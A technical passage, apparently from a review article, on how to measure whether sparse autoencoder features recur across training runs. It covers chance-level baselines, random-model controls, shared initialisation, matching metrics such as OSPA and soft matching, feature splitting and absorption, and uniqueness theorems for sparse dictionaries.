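Liu calculates the chance level from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines, and the calculated values agree with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%. In the small arithmetic transformer, decoders from different runs were still no more alike than random ones when the reconstruction error levelled off. With much longer training, the mean maximum cosine reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times chance. On one layer of Pythia-410M, SAEs of several widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance with enough training.

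Agreement is probably weaker in Pythia than in the arithmetic model, although the Pythia result looks better. The arithmetic model's multiple of 2.44 implies a chance level of 0.30, so a perfect score would be only 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, which puts chance at 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 features. If the Pythia SAEs were that size, their average cosine was about 0.4 to 0.6.

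A rescaled score is easier to compare across models. If $s$ is the score and $s_0$ the chance level,

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Four published results look like this on the new scale. The chance levels for the Pythia models are calculated for 16,384 features.

| SAEs trained on | Score | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, best TopK setting | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
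| Arithmetic transformer | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK without weight penalty | at most 0.32 | 0.17 | at most 0.18 |
| Networks that solve physics equations | 0.265–0.270 | 0.255 | 0.01–0.02 |

Song and colleagues reported a score of 0.82, which is far above chance. Jedryszek and Crook's Pythia-70M score is much closer to chance than to a perfect match.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports an even lower result. In runs with little compute and a stored set of activations, decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction appeared to have converged. If chance is 0.15, that is a difference of about 0.002.

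This should not count as a separate finding from *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, because the two abstracts are identical word for word. These two papers and Liu's therefore amount to at most two studies. Liu's paper may belong to the same project, since it has a similar subtitle and makes the same argument. Its abstract describes the arithmetic transformer and three Pythia models, but the shared abstract names no model, so it isn't clear whether any experiments overlap.

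The physics networks that Patil and colleagues studied show that a chance-level decoder score doesn't prove that two runs learned different things. Each feature had a counterpart in the other run whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86. Patil and colleagues' explanation is that the activity effectively fills only about three to six of the layer's 128 dimensions, so many different sets of directions can produce the same activations. But high correlations are also easy to get by chance in so few dimensions, especially when each feature has 512 candidates, so the activation score needs its own chance level.

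### Why random directions are a weak control

Two trained SAEs can score higher than random directions without sharing any features. Activation vectors tend to vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder directions point mostly along the high-variance ones. If two dictionaries each had 16,384 random directions confined to the same 100 dimensions, the average best cosine would be 0.38 instead of 0.14.

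Activations can also have a large mean, which makes the directions computed from them point closer together. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. For image embeddings from the vision model DinoV2, subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine from 0.298 to about zero.

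Suppose the directions in two dictionaries share a common part, so that any two have a cosine of $c_0$ on average, and are otherwise random. The best match then has a cosine of about

$$c_0 + (1 - c_0)\,s_0 .$$

With $c_0 = 0.362$ and $s_0 = 0.14$, this is 0.45. A smaller common part would be enough to produce the orphans' 0.33.

Scores that count matches above a threshold exceed chance even more easily. In 768 dimensions, the probability that any of 16,384 random directions has a cosine above 0.7 with a given feature is less than $10^{-100}$. The shared fraction expected by chance is therefore effectively zero, and a single shared feature would exceed it.

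Patil and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether features follow physical quantities. When they shuffled each quantity across points in space and time, every quantity passed the test, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that almost any network's activations have. They then used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls. Only 13 of 25 quantities had a feature that followed them more closely than the 95th percentile of the controls.

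The control should also go through the same search as the real comparison. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) matches features of models trained on hospital data by searching among candidates with similar decoder directions. Its random baseline uses the same search and the same number of candidates per feature, but draws the candidates at random. Otherwise, the real comparison could score higher just because it had more candidates to choose from.

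### Training on a random transformer

A stronger control is to train the SAEs on a language model with random weights, keeping the text, the architecture and the SAE training the same.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, and they scored how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the feature fires. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained model. Features from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. Such features are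 easy to describe accurately, but the descriptions reveal little about what a model has learned.

Agreement across seeds distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from a randomly initialised one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the random model, the share of stable features fell sharply and most were unstable, over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many automatic explanations of these features still scored well. The text and the SAE's design are therefore not enough to produce the stability seen on the trained GPT-2.

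It is less clear how much of that stability comes from individual learned features. Random weights also change the mean of the activations and how they spread across dimensions, and both affect cosines. One could separate these effects by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If those SAEs matched each other as well as the originals did, the mean and covariance would be enough to explain the score.

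*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the SAE instead of the model. Some of its baselines keep the decoder or the encoder fixed at its random starting weights. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Two SAEs with decoders frozen at different random values would agree only at chance level, so measuring decoder agreement would reveal a failure that barely affects the other three scores.

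### Starting from the same weights

Agreement between two runs means little if they began with the same weights. Suppose both runs start from the same decoder, and training moves each direction to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. If the two runs move in unrelated ways, directions in the same position will still have a cosine of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ with each other. This is more than four times chance, even though the runs learned nothing in common.

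Training could plausibly move decoder directions only slightly. One baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and is still competitive with a fully trained SAE.

Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study, which matched features across adjacent layers of Gemma 2, got good results partly because the Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed. A simple check for a shared start is to count the matched pairs whose features have the same position in both dictionaries. Two runs that start independently will have only one such pair on average, so hundreds would suggest a shared start.

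Archetypal SAEs are the clearest known case of agreement that doesn't come from training. Fel and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as a more stable design, in which every decoder direction is a weighted average of representative activations, usually cluster centres. But in the standard setup, every run starts with the same cluster centres as its decoder, so the runs agree perfectly before training begins, as Brzozowski and Chung point out.

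They tested the explanation by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting decoder. The table shows their distances converted to average matched cosines, measured after centring the activations.

| SAE and starting decoder | DinoV2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With a shared start, the ordinary SAE agreed better across runs than the archetypal one, so the high score did not require the archetypal constraint. The ordinary SAE also reconstructed the activations better.

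Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on Pythia-160M and tracked the mean maximum cosine during training. It began at about 0.12, close to the 0.13 expected for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. After 50 million tokens it was 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this experiment. They tried only one layer of one language model and one class of images, without varying the settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere.

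The uncentred cosine is a second problem. According to Brzozowski and Chung, the archetypal paper describes standardising the activations, but the public code does not do so. If so, any dictionary that stays near the mean activation would look stable. Their main objection is to the shared starting point, which is a problem under any measure.

High agreement during training can also be temporary. When Liu reset dead features in the arithmetic transformer's SAEs, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the score from training without resets. Tracking the score from the first step would reveal both such spikes and a shared start.

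Runs can also share batch order. Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept it fixed across seeds, so their scores measure sensitivity to initialisation. Agreement could be lower if the order changed too.

### Thirty-six pairs from nine runs

The 36 pairs that Paulo and Belrose compared are not independent, because each run appears in eight of them. If one run turned out badly, all eight of its pairs would have low scores.

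A simple model shows how much this matters. Write the score of runs $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much run $i$ raises or lowers all its scores, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If these terms are independent with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average over all pairs of $n$ runs has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)} .$$

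Treating the pairs as independent would give a variance of $2(2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)/(n(n-1))$. When differences between runs dominate, this variance is too small by a factor of $n - 1$, so with nine runs the standard error would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. If $\sigma_a^2$ is zero, the two formulas agree.

A better way to estimate the error is to leave out one run at a time, along with all its pairs, and measure how much the average changes. This works poorly with three runs, because each average then comes from a single pair.

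The same dependence affects the curve that Paulo and Belrose used to argue that some features would stay unique no matter how many runs one trained, because every point on it comes from the same nine runs. If their test assumed the points were independent, it overstated the evidence that the curve levels off above zero.

Comparing one anchor run with 95 others gives each of the anchor's features 95 chances to reappear, so its reappearance probability is well estimated. But the share of stable features can vary with the choice of anchor, because different anchors have different features. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the analysis with five anchors to measure this variation.

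### What to report with a score

A reader needs the following to interpret an agreement score:

- **The comparison:** the matching rule, whether it ignores signs, the dimension, the number of live features in each run, and whether the activations were centred.
- **Chance:** the score of random dictionaries of the same sizes under the same matching rule, next to the raw score.
- **A trained control:** the score of SAEs trained in the same way on a model with random weights.
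- **What the runs share:** starting weights, batch order and training data, with the agreement before training as well as after it.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs as well as the number of pairs, with an error estimate that leaves out whole runs.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also recommends reporting reconstruction quality, activation agreement on new data, and a test against known features or effects on the model.

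## How should matching treat dictionaries of different sizes and features that split?

If run A has 16,384 features and run B has 65,536, one-to-one matching leaves at least 49,152 of B's features unmatched. Some of these may be new, and others may be narrower versions of a feature that A already has. The problem can also arise between runs with identical settings, since the number of dead features varies by seed. A comparison therefore needs a rule for surplus features and a way to recognise when one feature has split into several.

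### Three charges for a surplus feature

Song and colleagues define a general mean correlation coefficient (MCC), of which PW-MCC is the equal-size case. For dictionaries with $m \le n$ features, it pairs only as many features as the smaller one has:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |c_{i,\pi(i)}| ,$$

where $\pi$ gives each feature of the smaller dictionary its own partner in the larger. Surplus features cost nothing, so a dictionary contained in a larger one scores a perfect 1. Adding features to the larger dictionary can never lower the score, because the old pairing is still available. This also means that two dictionaries with nothing in common can both score 1 against a third that contains them both.

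FARO loss, with equal penalties, charges each surplus feature the number of tokens on which it fires.

A third rule comes from multi-target tracking, where software estimates how many objects are present and where they are. The estimate can get both the number and the positions wrong. To score it, Schuhmacher, Vo and Vo (2008), in *A Consistent Metric for Performance Evaluation of Multi-Object Filters*, introduced the optimal subpattern assignment (OSPA) metric. It caps the distance between two objects at a cutoff $c$ and charges the full $c$ for each unmatched object. For sets $X$ and $Y$ with $m \le n$ members,

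$$\text{OSPA}(X,Y) = \left[\frac{1}{n}\left(\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min\big(c,\, d(x_i, y_{\pi(i)})\big)^p + c^p\,(n-m)\right)\right]^{1/p} .$$

The order $p$ controls how heavily large errors count. In one of their examples, seven of ten points have a partner 90 metres away and three have none. With $c = 200$ metres and $p = 1$, the distance is $(7 \times 90 + 3 \times 200)/10 = 123$ metres.

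Jaccard matching with padding is OSPA with $p = 1$ and $c = 1$, except that OSPA divides the total by $n$, the number of live features in the larger run. Schuhmacher and colleagues allow any metric that never exceeds $c$ in place of the capped distance, and Jaccard distance never exceeds 1. An empty feature is at distance 1 from every live feature, so each padded pair adds exactly $c$.

That division could have broken the triangle inequality, since the three comparisons may have different divisors. Schuhmacher and colleagues prove that it holds for every $p$ and $c$, and the Jaccard case has a short proof. Let $D$ be the total before division, which already obeys the inequality. In going from $X$ to $W$ through $Y$, the divisors matter only if $Y$ is the largest. Suppose $Y$ has $n$ features and the larger of $X$ and $W$ has $\ell$. Fill $X$ and $W$ up to $n$ with placeholders at distance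 1 from everything, including each other. The triangle inequality for sets of equal size then gives

$$D(X,W) + (n - \ell) \;\le\; D(X,Y) + D(Y,W) .$$

Since $D(X,W)$ is at most $\ell$, the left side is at least $\tfrac{n}{\ell} D(X,W)$. Dividing both sides by $n$ completes the proof.

This example shows how the three rules differ. Run A has features A1 and A2, and run B has B1, B2 and B3. A1 and B1 are identical. A2 and B2 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each fires on 100 tokens, including 80 on which both fire. B3 is orthogonal to both of run A's features and fires on none of the same tokens.

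| | Without B3 | B3 fires on 5 tokens | B3 fires on 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FARO loss | 40 | 45 | 540 |
| OSPA distance | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

B3 has no effect on MCC. If B3 is rare, it barely changes FARO loss, while OSPA's penalty is the same for rare and common features.

At order 1, the OSPA distance is the sum of one part for imperfect pairs (here 0.11) and one for surplus features (0.33). The surplus part is $(n-m)/n$. For SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 live features, it is 0.75 even if every feature of the smaller SAE recurs exactly in the larger. Reporting the two parts separately keeps the size difference from hiding how good the matches are.

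Researchers can also use the cutoff to discount weak matches. With $c = 0.5$, a pair with a Jaccard similarity below 0.5 receives the same penalty as a surplus feature. The choice of cutoff can change a comparison considerably. When Schuhmacher and colleagues compared two tracking methods, the errors were about 11 and 12 metres with a cutoff of 30 metres, but 300 and 500 metres with a cutoff of 2,828 metres.

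Like the undivided Jaccard total, OSPA favours pairing two features that have nothing in common. *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) drops the division by $n$ and penalises unmatched objects on each side separately, and the result is still a metric. In the standard version with order 1, each unmatched object adds $c/2$ to the total. Two disjoint features then add the same amount whether or not they are paired, so the solver can leave both unmatched.

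When runs A and B train TopK SAEs with the same $k$ and B has the larger dictionary, B cannot contain exact copies of all A's features and also use its extra ones, because the copies would fill all $k$ places on every token. If B's extra features fire, some of the features it shares with A must fire less often than they do in A.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one broad feature in one SAE appears as several narrower features in another. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that split into three features in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

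Suppose run A has one feature that fires on 1,000 tokens starting with L, in either case. Run B has separate features for uppercase and lowercase L, and each fires on 500 of those tokens. One-to-one matching pairs A's feature with one of B's features and counts the other as new, even though A's feature also fires on all 500 of the other's tokens. B's two features match A's equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

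The FARO loss is 1,000, with 500 for the tokens missing from the matched half and 500 for the unmatched half. It would also be 1,000 if run B had no feature for L. For a split into $r$ equal parts the loss is $2000(1 - 1/r)$, so splitting a feature into three or more parts gives a larger loss than omitting it. OSPA penalizes splitting slightly less, giving a distance of 0.75 for the two halves and 1 for a missing feature.

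Chanin and colleagues also describe feature absorption, in which a broad feature stops firing on certain tokens because a narrower feature fires in its place. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's cosine with the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so adds a similar amount of that direction. When they removed the "starts with S" component, ablating the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

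This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $u$ represents a broad property and $v$ a narrow one that never occurs without it. When both properties are present, the input is $u + v$. Separate features for $u$ and $v$ need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the same reconstruction, so its L1 penalty is lower. In a TopK SAE, using the single feature frees one of the $k$ places.

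Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on synthetic data with four true features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, which fired on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, which fired on 25%. The SAE learned the combined direction for the narrow feature, and its broad feature fired only when the narrow one was absent. If another run kept the two apart, the matched pairs would look like this:

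| | Cosine of directions | Jaccard similarity of firing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Broad feature | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Narrow feature | 0.71 | 1.00 |

One-to-one matching pairs the right features here, but neither Jaccard similarity nor cosine similarity alone detects both changes. If narrower features absorbed 80% of the broad feature's tokens, its Jaccard similarity would fall to 0.2 while its cosine similarity stayed at 1.

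Some SAE designs try to prevent splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the first features stay general. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they substantially reduce both problems on Gemma-2-2B but don't guarantee the same features in every run. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a penalty on redundant activations. Hierarchical designs don't necessarily make matching easier. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical designs don't identify which narrow features belong to which broad one, so anyone comparing two runs would still have to work that out.

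### Are the surplus features new?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one should reduce the reconstruction error if the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacks. If the smaller SAE already has that information, adding the feature counts it twice and the error should rise.

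A feature's cosine with the nearest feature in the smaller SAE was a good predictor of whether it would reduce or increase the error. On GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their cosine was below 0.7 and increase it if their cosine was higher. On Gemma-2-2B the dividing line was about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 would label many features there as new when they mostly repeat what the smaller SAE has.

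Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no neighbour in the smallest SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding these features to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest's, so the new features account for roughly half of the improvement. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

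Variation between runs probably explains only a small part of that 43%, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of features had a neighbour above 0.7.

For the other features, they linked every pair across the two SAEs with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. A group can hold several features from each SAE, so it can represent a split. But two features that both match a third may not match each other, so a large group may also contain features that have little in common.

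Some of the larger SAE's features were close to several features in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE has six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger SAE needs one active feature per input instead of two.

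Suppose the nine combinations are equally common, the six original directions are orthogonal, and each combination, such as "blue square", points midway between its colour and its shape. One-to-one matching then pairs six of the nine combinations with a colour or shape at a Jaccard similarity of one third and leaves three unmatched. The OSPA distance is $(6 \times \tfrac23 + 3)/9 = 0.78$, although both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. Nearest-neighbour matching is no more reliable here. Every nearest cosine is 0.71, so every feature in both SAEs has a match at a threshold of 0.7, and none has a match at 0.75.

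Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations like this by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. For example, it broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a feature's parts to pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

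The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain less than a tenth, so the decoder directions share structure. But nearly half the variance is unexplained, and describing "Einstein" as a combination of parts doesn't show that the language model builds it from them.

### Letting features share partners

The simplest way to allow for splitting is many-to-one matching, which can match both halves of the L feature to their parent feature. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) applies a version of this to neurons, choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlation on another, so that a partner that correlated well by chance on the first set doesn't inflate the score.

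Many-to-one scores depend on which dictionary comes first, and they make a large dictionary look similar to almost everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two three-neuron networks, X and Y, and a six-neuron network, Z. X and Y both score 1 against Z but 0 against each other. One-to-one matching that ignores surplus neurons gives the same result.

Their alternative is a form of optimal transport. Each of the $m$ neurons in the first network gets weight $1/m$, each of the $n$ in the second gets $1/n$, and the method finds the cheapest way of moving the first set of weights onto the second:

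$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \|x_i - y_j\|^2} .$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are lists of activations, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. Each row of $P$ sums to $1/m$ and each column to $1/n$. The optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing when the networks are the same size, but a neuron can divide its weight among several partners when the sizes differ. The distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The corresponding correlation score is 0.5 between X and Z and 0.5 between Y and Z.

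For SAEs, one could compute the soft matching distance with Jaccard distance as the cost and without the square root. The result can never exceed the OSPA distance. One allowed transport plan follows the best one-to-one pairing and moves weight $1/n$ from each of A's features to its partner. The remaining weight goes to B's surplus features at a cost of at most 1 per unit, and the cost in OSPA is exactly 1. Soft matching therefore gives a lower distance when the surplus features resemble something in A, as the second half of a split does.

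However, it can miss duplicates, because a dictionary that lists every feature twice is at distance zero from the original. Schuhmacher and colleagues criticised an earlier transport distance in tracking for this reason. In their tests, one method reported about twice as many objects as there were, yet its transport distance was about the same as that of a method that got the number right on average. Under OSPA, the first method's error was 75 metres and the second's was 35 metres.

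Equal weights cause a different problem when only some features split. Suppose A has two features, and B has an exact copy of one and two halves of the other. The copied feature has weight 1/2 in A but only 1/3 in B, so a sixth of the total weight must move from it to an unrelated half. Weighting features by how often they fire avoids this, because the two halves together fire as often as the feature they came from. The energy weights that Suvorikova and colleagues use have a similar effect. But frequent features then dominate the result, as with FARO loss.

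Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, match only a fraction $s$ of the total weight, chosen to give the closest match, and leave the rest unmatched. In one simulation, they compared a network of 100 units with two candidates. The first contained all 100 units plus 60 units of noise, and the second had 100 units, of which 80 matched. Partial matching correctly scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645. Ordinary soft matching scored the second higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the noise too.

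The choice of $s$ matters because a small enough fraction makes any two dictionaries that share a feature look identical. Kapoor and colleagues calculate the cost for many values of $s$ and choose the value where the cost curve bends most sharply. In another simulation, with 100 true pairs between sets of 120 and 190 units, this rule chose an $s$ large enough for 90 pairs. The rule may work less well for SAEs if their matches range smoothly from good to bad, because the curve would then have no clear bend.

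Partial matching also breaks the triangle inequality. With $s = 1/2$ and two disjoint features $S$ and $T$, the dictionary $\{S, T\}$ is at distance zero from both $\{S\}$ and $\{T\}$, but $\{S\}$ and $\{T\}$ are 0.5 apart.

Leaving units out during matching can work better than discarding weak pairs afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on two image-recognition networks trained from different random starts. Removing the units that partial matching left out improved the alignment almost as much as an exhaustive search. Forcing a full match and then removing the units with the lowest correlations did much worse. Most SAE studies apply their cosine threshold after matching, so it is worth checking whether they have the same problem.

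The next table applies these rules to two cases, using Jaccard distance for every rule except FARO loss. In both cases, run A has two features that each fire on 1,000 tokens and never fire together. In the first case, run B has exact copies of both features plus an unrelated feature that also fires on 1,000 tokens. In the second, run B has a copy of one feature and two features that split the other's tokens equally.

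| Rule | Extra feature | Split feature | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, surplus ignored | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| FARO loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| OSPA | 0.33 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour, A to B | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Nearest neighbour, B to A | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| Soft matching, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.42 | Yes, if duplicates don't count |
| Soft matching, weighted by firings | 0.33 | 0.25 | Yes, if duplicates don't count |
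| Partial soft matching, $s = 2/3$ | 0 | 0.25 | No |

The figures for partial matching are averages over the weight that moves. FARO loss is the same for both cases, and OSPA scores the split as the larger change. Among the rules that penalize the extra feature, only soft matching weighted by firings scores the split as the smaller change.

### Comparing features by the contexts they fire in

Transport can also compare two individual features instead of two dictionaries. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each feature by the model's activation vectors at the tokens where the feature fires most strongly, weighting each vector by how strongly the feature fires there. The distance between two features is the cost of moving one weighted set of vectors onto the other.

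The method was built to match features across layers of a model, not across seeds. Decoder directions from distant layers are hard to compare because the layers represent text differently. The method avoids this problem by taking the activation vectors for both features from the same layer. A language model judged whether the two features in each of 100 matched pairs had similar descriptions.

| Layers matched | Similar, transport | Similar, decoder cosine |
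|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% |

The gain is large on Gemma-2-2B and small on GPT-2. The test may favour transport, since the descriptions come from the tokens on which the features fire and transport uses similar information to match them. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches and measured the language model's prediction error, the two methods gave nearly the same results. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the errors were 2.7478 and 2.7477.

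The method could be applied to two seeds to recognise related features that never fire on the same token, such as the two halves of the L feature, but that would also make it easy to mistake one half for the other. The transport cost between two features can obey the triangle inequality if the cost between activation vectors does. However, Cao and colleagues match each feature to its nearest neighbour, so the matching is many-to-one and does not produce a metric between dictionaries.

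### When to report two numbers

A two-way report, which gives the share of A's features found in B and the share of B's features found in A, is most useful when the dictionaries differ in size. If B is four times as large as A and contains exact copies of all of A's features, the shares are 100% and 25%, and the OSPA distance is 0.75. If A and B are the same size and a quarter of their features match exactly, with nothing else in common, the OSPA distance is still 0.75, but both shares are 25%.

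If one-to-one matching produces $q$ pairs that pass the threshold between dictionaries of sizes $m$ and $n$, the shares of matched features are $q/m$ and $q/n$, so either share can be computed from the other and the two sizes. With many-to-one matching, the shares can differ even when the dictionaries are the same size, because several features in one run may match the same feature in the other.

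To tell a split feature from a new one, it helps to measure coverage, the share of a feature's firings on which its partner also fires:

$$\text{coverage of } S \text{ by } T = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|} .$$

The parent covers all of the firings of each half of the L feature (coverage 1), while either half covers only half of the parent's (coverage 0.5). A new feature would have low coverage by every feature in the other run. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens will cover about 30% of an unrelated feature's firings by chance, so coverage by very frequent features needs careful interpretation. High coverage of one half also doesn't show that the other half exists, so a claim that a feature has split should include the coverage of the parent by all its parts together.

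A single distance is more convenient for grouping many runs by similarity or following one run through training, and the triangle inequality helps with both. OSPA suits these uses when the runs have similar numbers of live features and few splits. If splitting is common, soft matching weighted by firings is better, as long as the researcher separately checks for duplicate features.

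## Why do runs that fit the data equally well learn different features?

Two runs can have the same reconstruction error and different features whenever the training loss has more than one good solution. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which data built from a few directions at a time has only one solution, apart from reordering and rescaling. SAEs trained on language models do not meet all of these conditions, and the unmet ones help explain which features change from run to run.

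### When the data allow only one dictionary

Call a list of activations $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero, and let $D$ be the matrix of decoder directions. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if two different $k$-sparse lists never give the same output:

$$D f = D f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f' .$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse lists has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the condition means that every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent.

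The toy directions $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ satisfy the condition at $k = 1$, because no two of them lie on the same line. They fail it at $k = 2$, because the input $(4,4)$ equals both $4d_1 + 4d_2$ and $d_1 + 5d_3$. Two SAEs with these directions could both reconstruct $(4,4)$ perfectly and disagree about which features are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

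Song and colleagues base their case for reproducible features on a uniqueness theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011). If a true dictionary of $F$ features satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$, Hillar and Sommer show how to choose $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ sparse activation lists whose resulting inputs determine the dictionary. Any $F$ directions that reproduce these inputs exactly, with at most $k$ active at a time, must be the true directions up to order, length and sign.

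The proof for $k = 1$ is short. Each true feature produces inputs on its own line through the origin, and one learned feature can cover only one line. Covering all $F$ lines with $F$ learned features therefore requires exactly one learned feature per line.

For larger $k$, the proof groups the inputs by which $k$ true features are active. Each of the $\binom{F}{k}$ groups contains $k\binom{F}{k}$ inputs. A learned dictionary also has only $\binom{F}{k}$ sets of $k$ features, so at least $k$ inputs in each group must use the same set. Those inputs are linearly independent, so the $k$ learned directions must span the same subspace as the $k$ true ones. Intersecting the subspaces of different groups then isolates single directions. For example, the plane of features 1 and 2 and the plane of features 1 and 3 share only the line of feature 1.

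The last step works only if features occur in varied combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that the data need not contain every group. Among other conditions, each feature must be the only one common to all the groups that contain it. A narrow feature that never occurs without a broader one violates this condition. For example, the word "short" never occurs without the property of starting with S. These are the cases in which feature absorption occurs.

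### How close real SAEs come to the conditions

A TopK SAE uses at most $k$ features per token, but this doesn't show that the language model built the activation vector from $k$ directions. The theorem also allows negative activations, which ordinary SAEs do not, so a true feature that takes both signs needs two learned features pointing in opposite directions. According to Nelson and colleagues, trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. A dictionary that contains both $d$ and $-d$ fails the spark condition.

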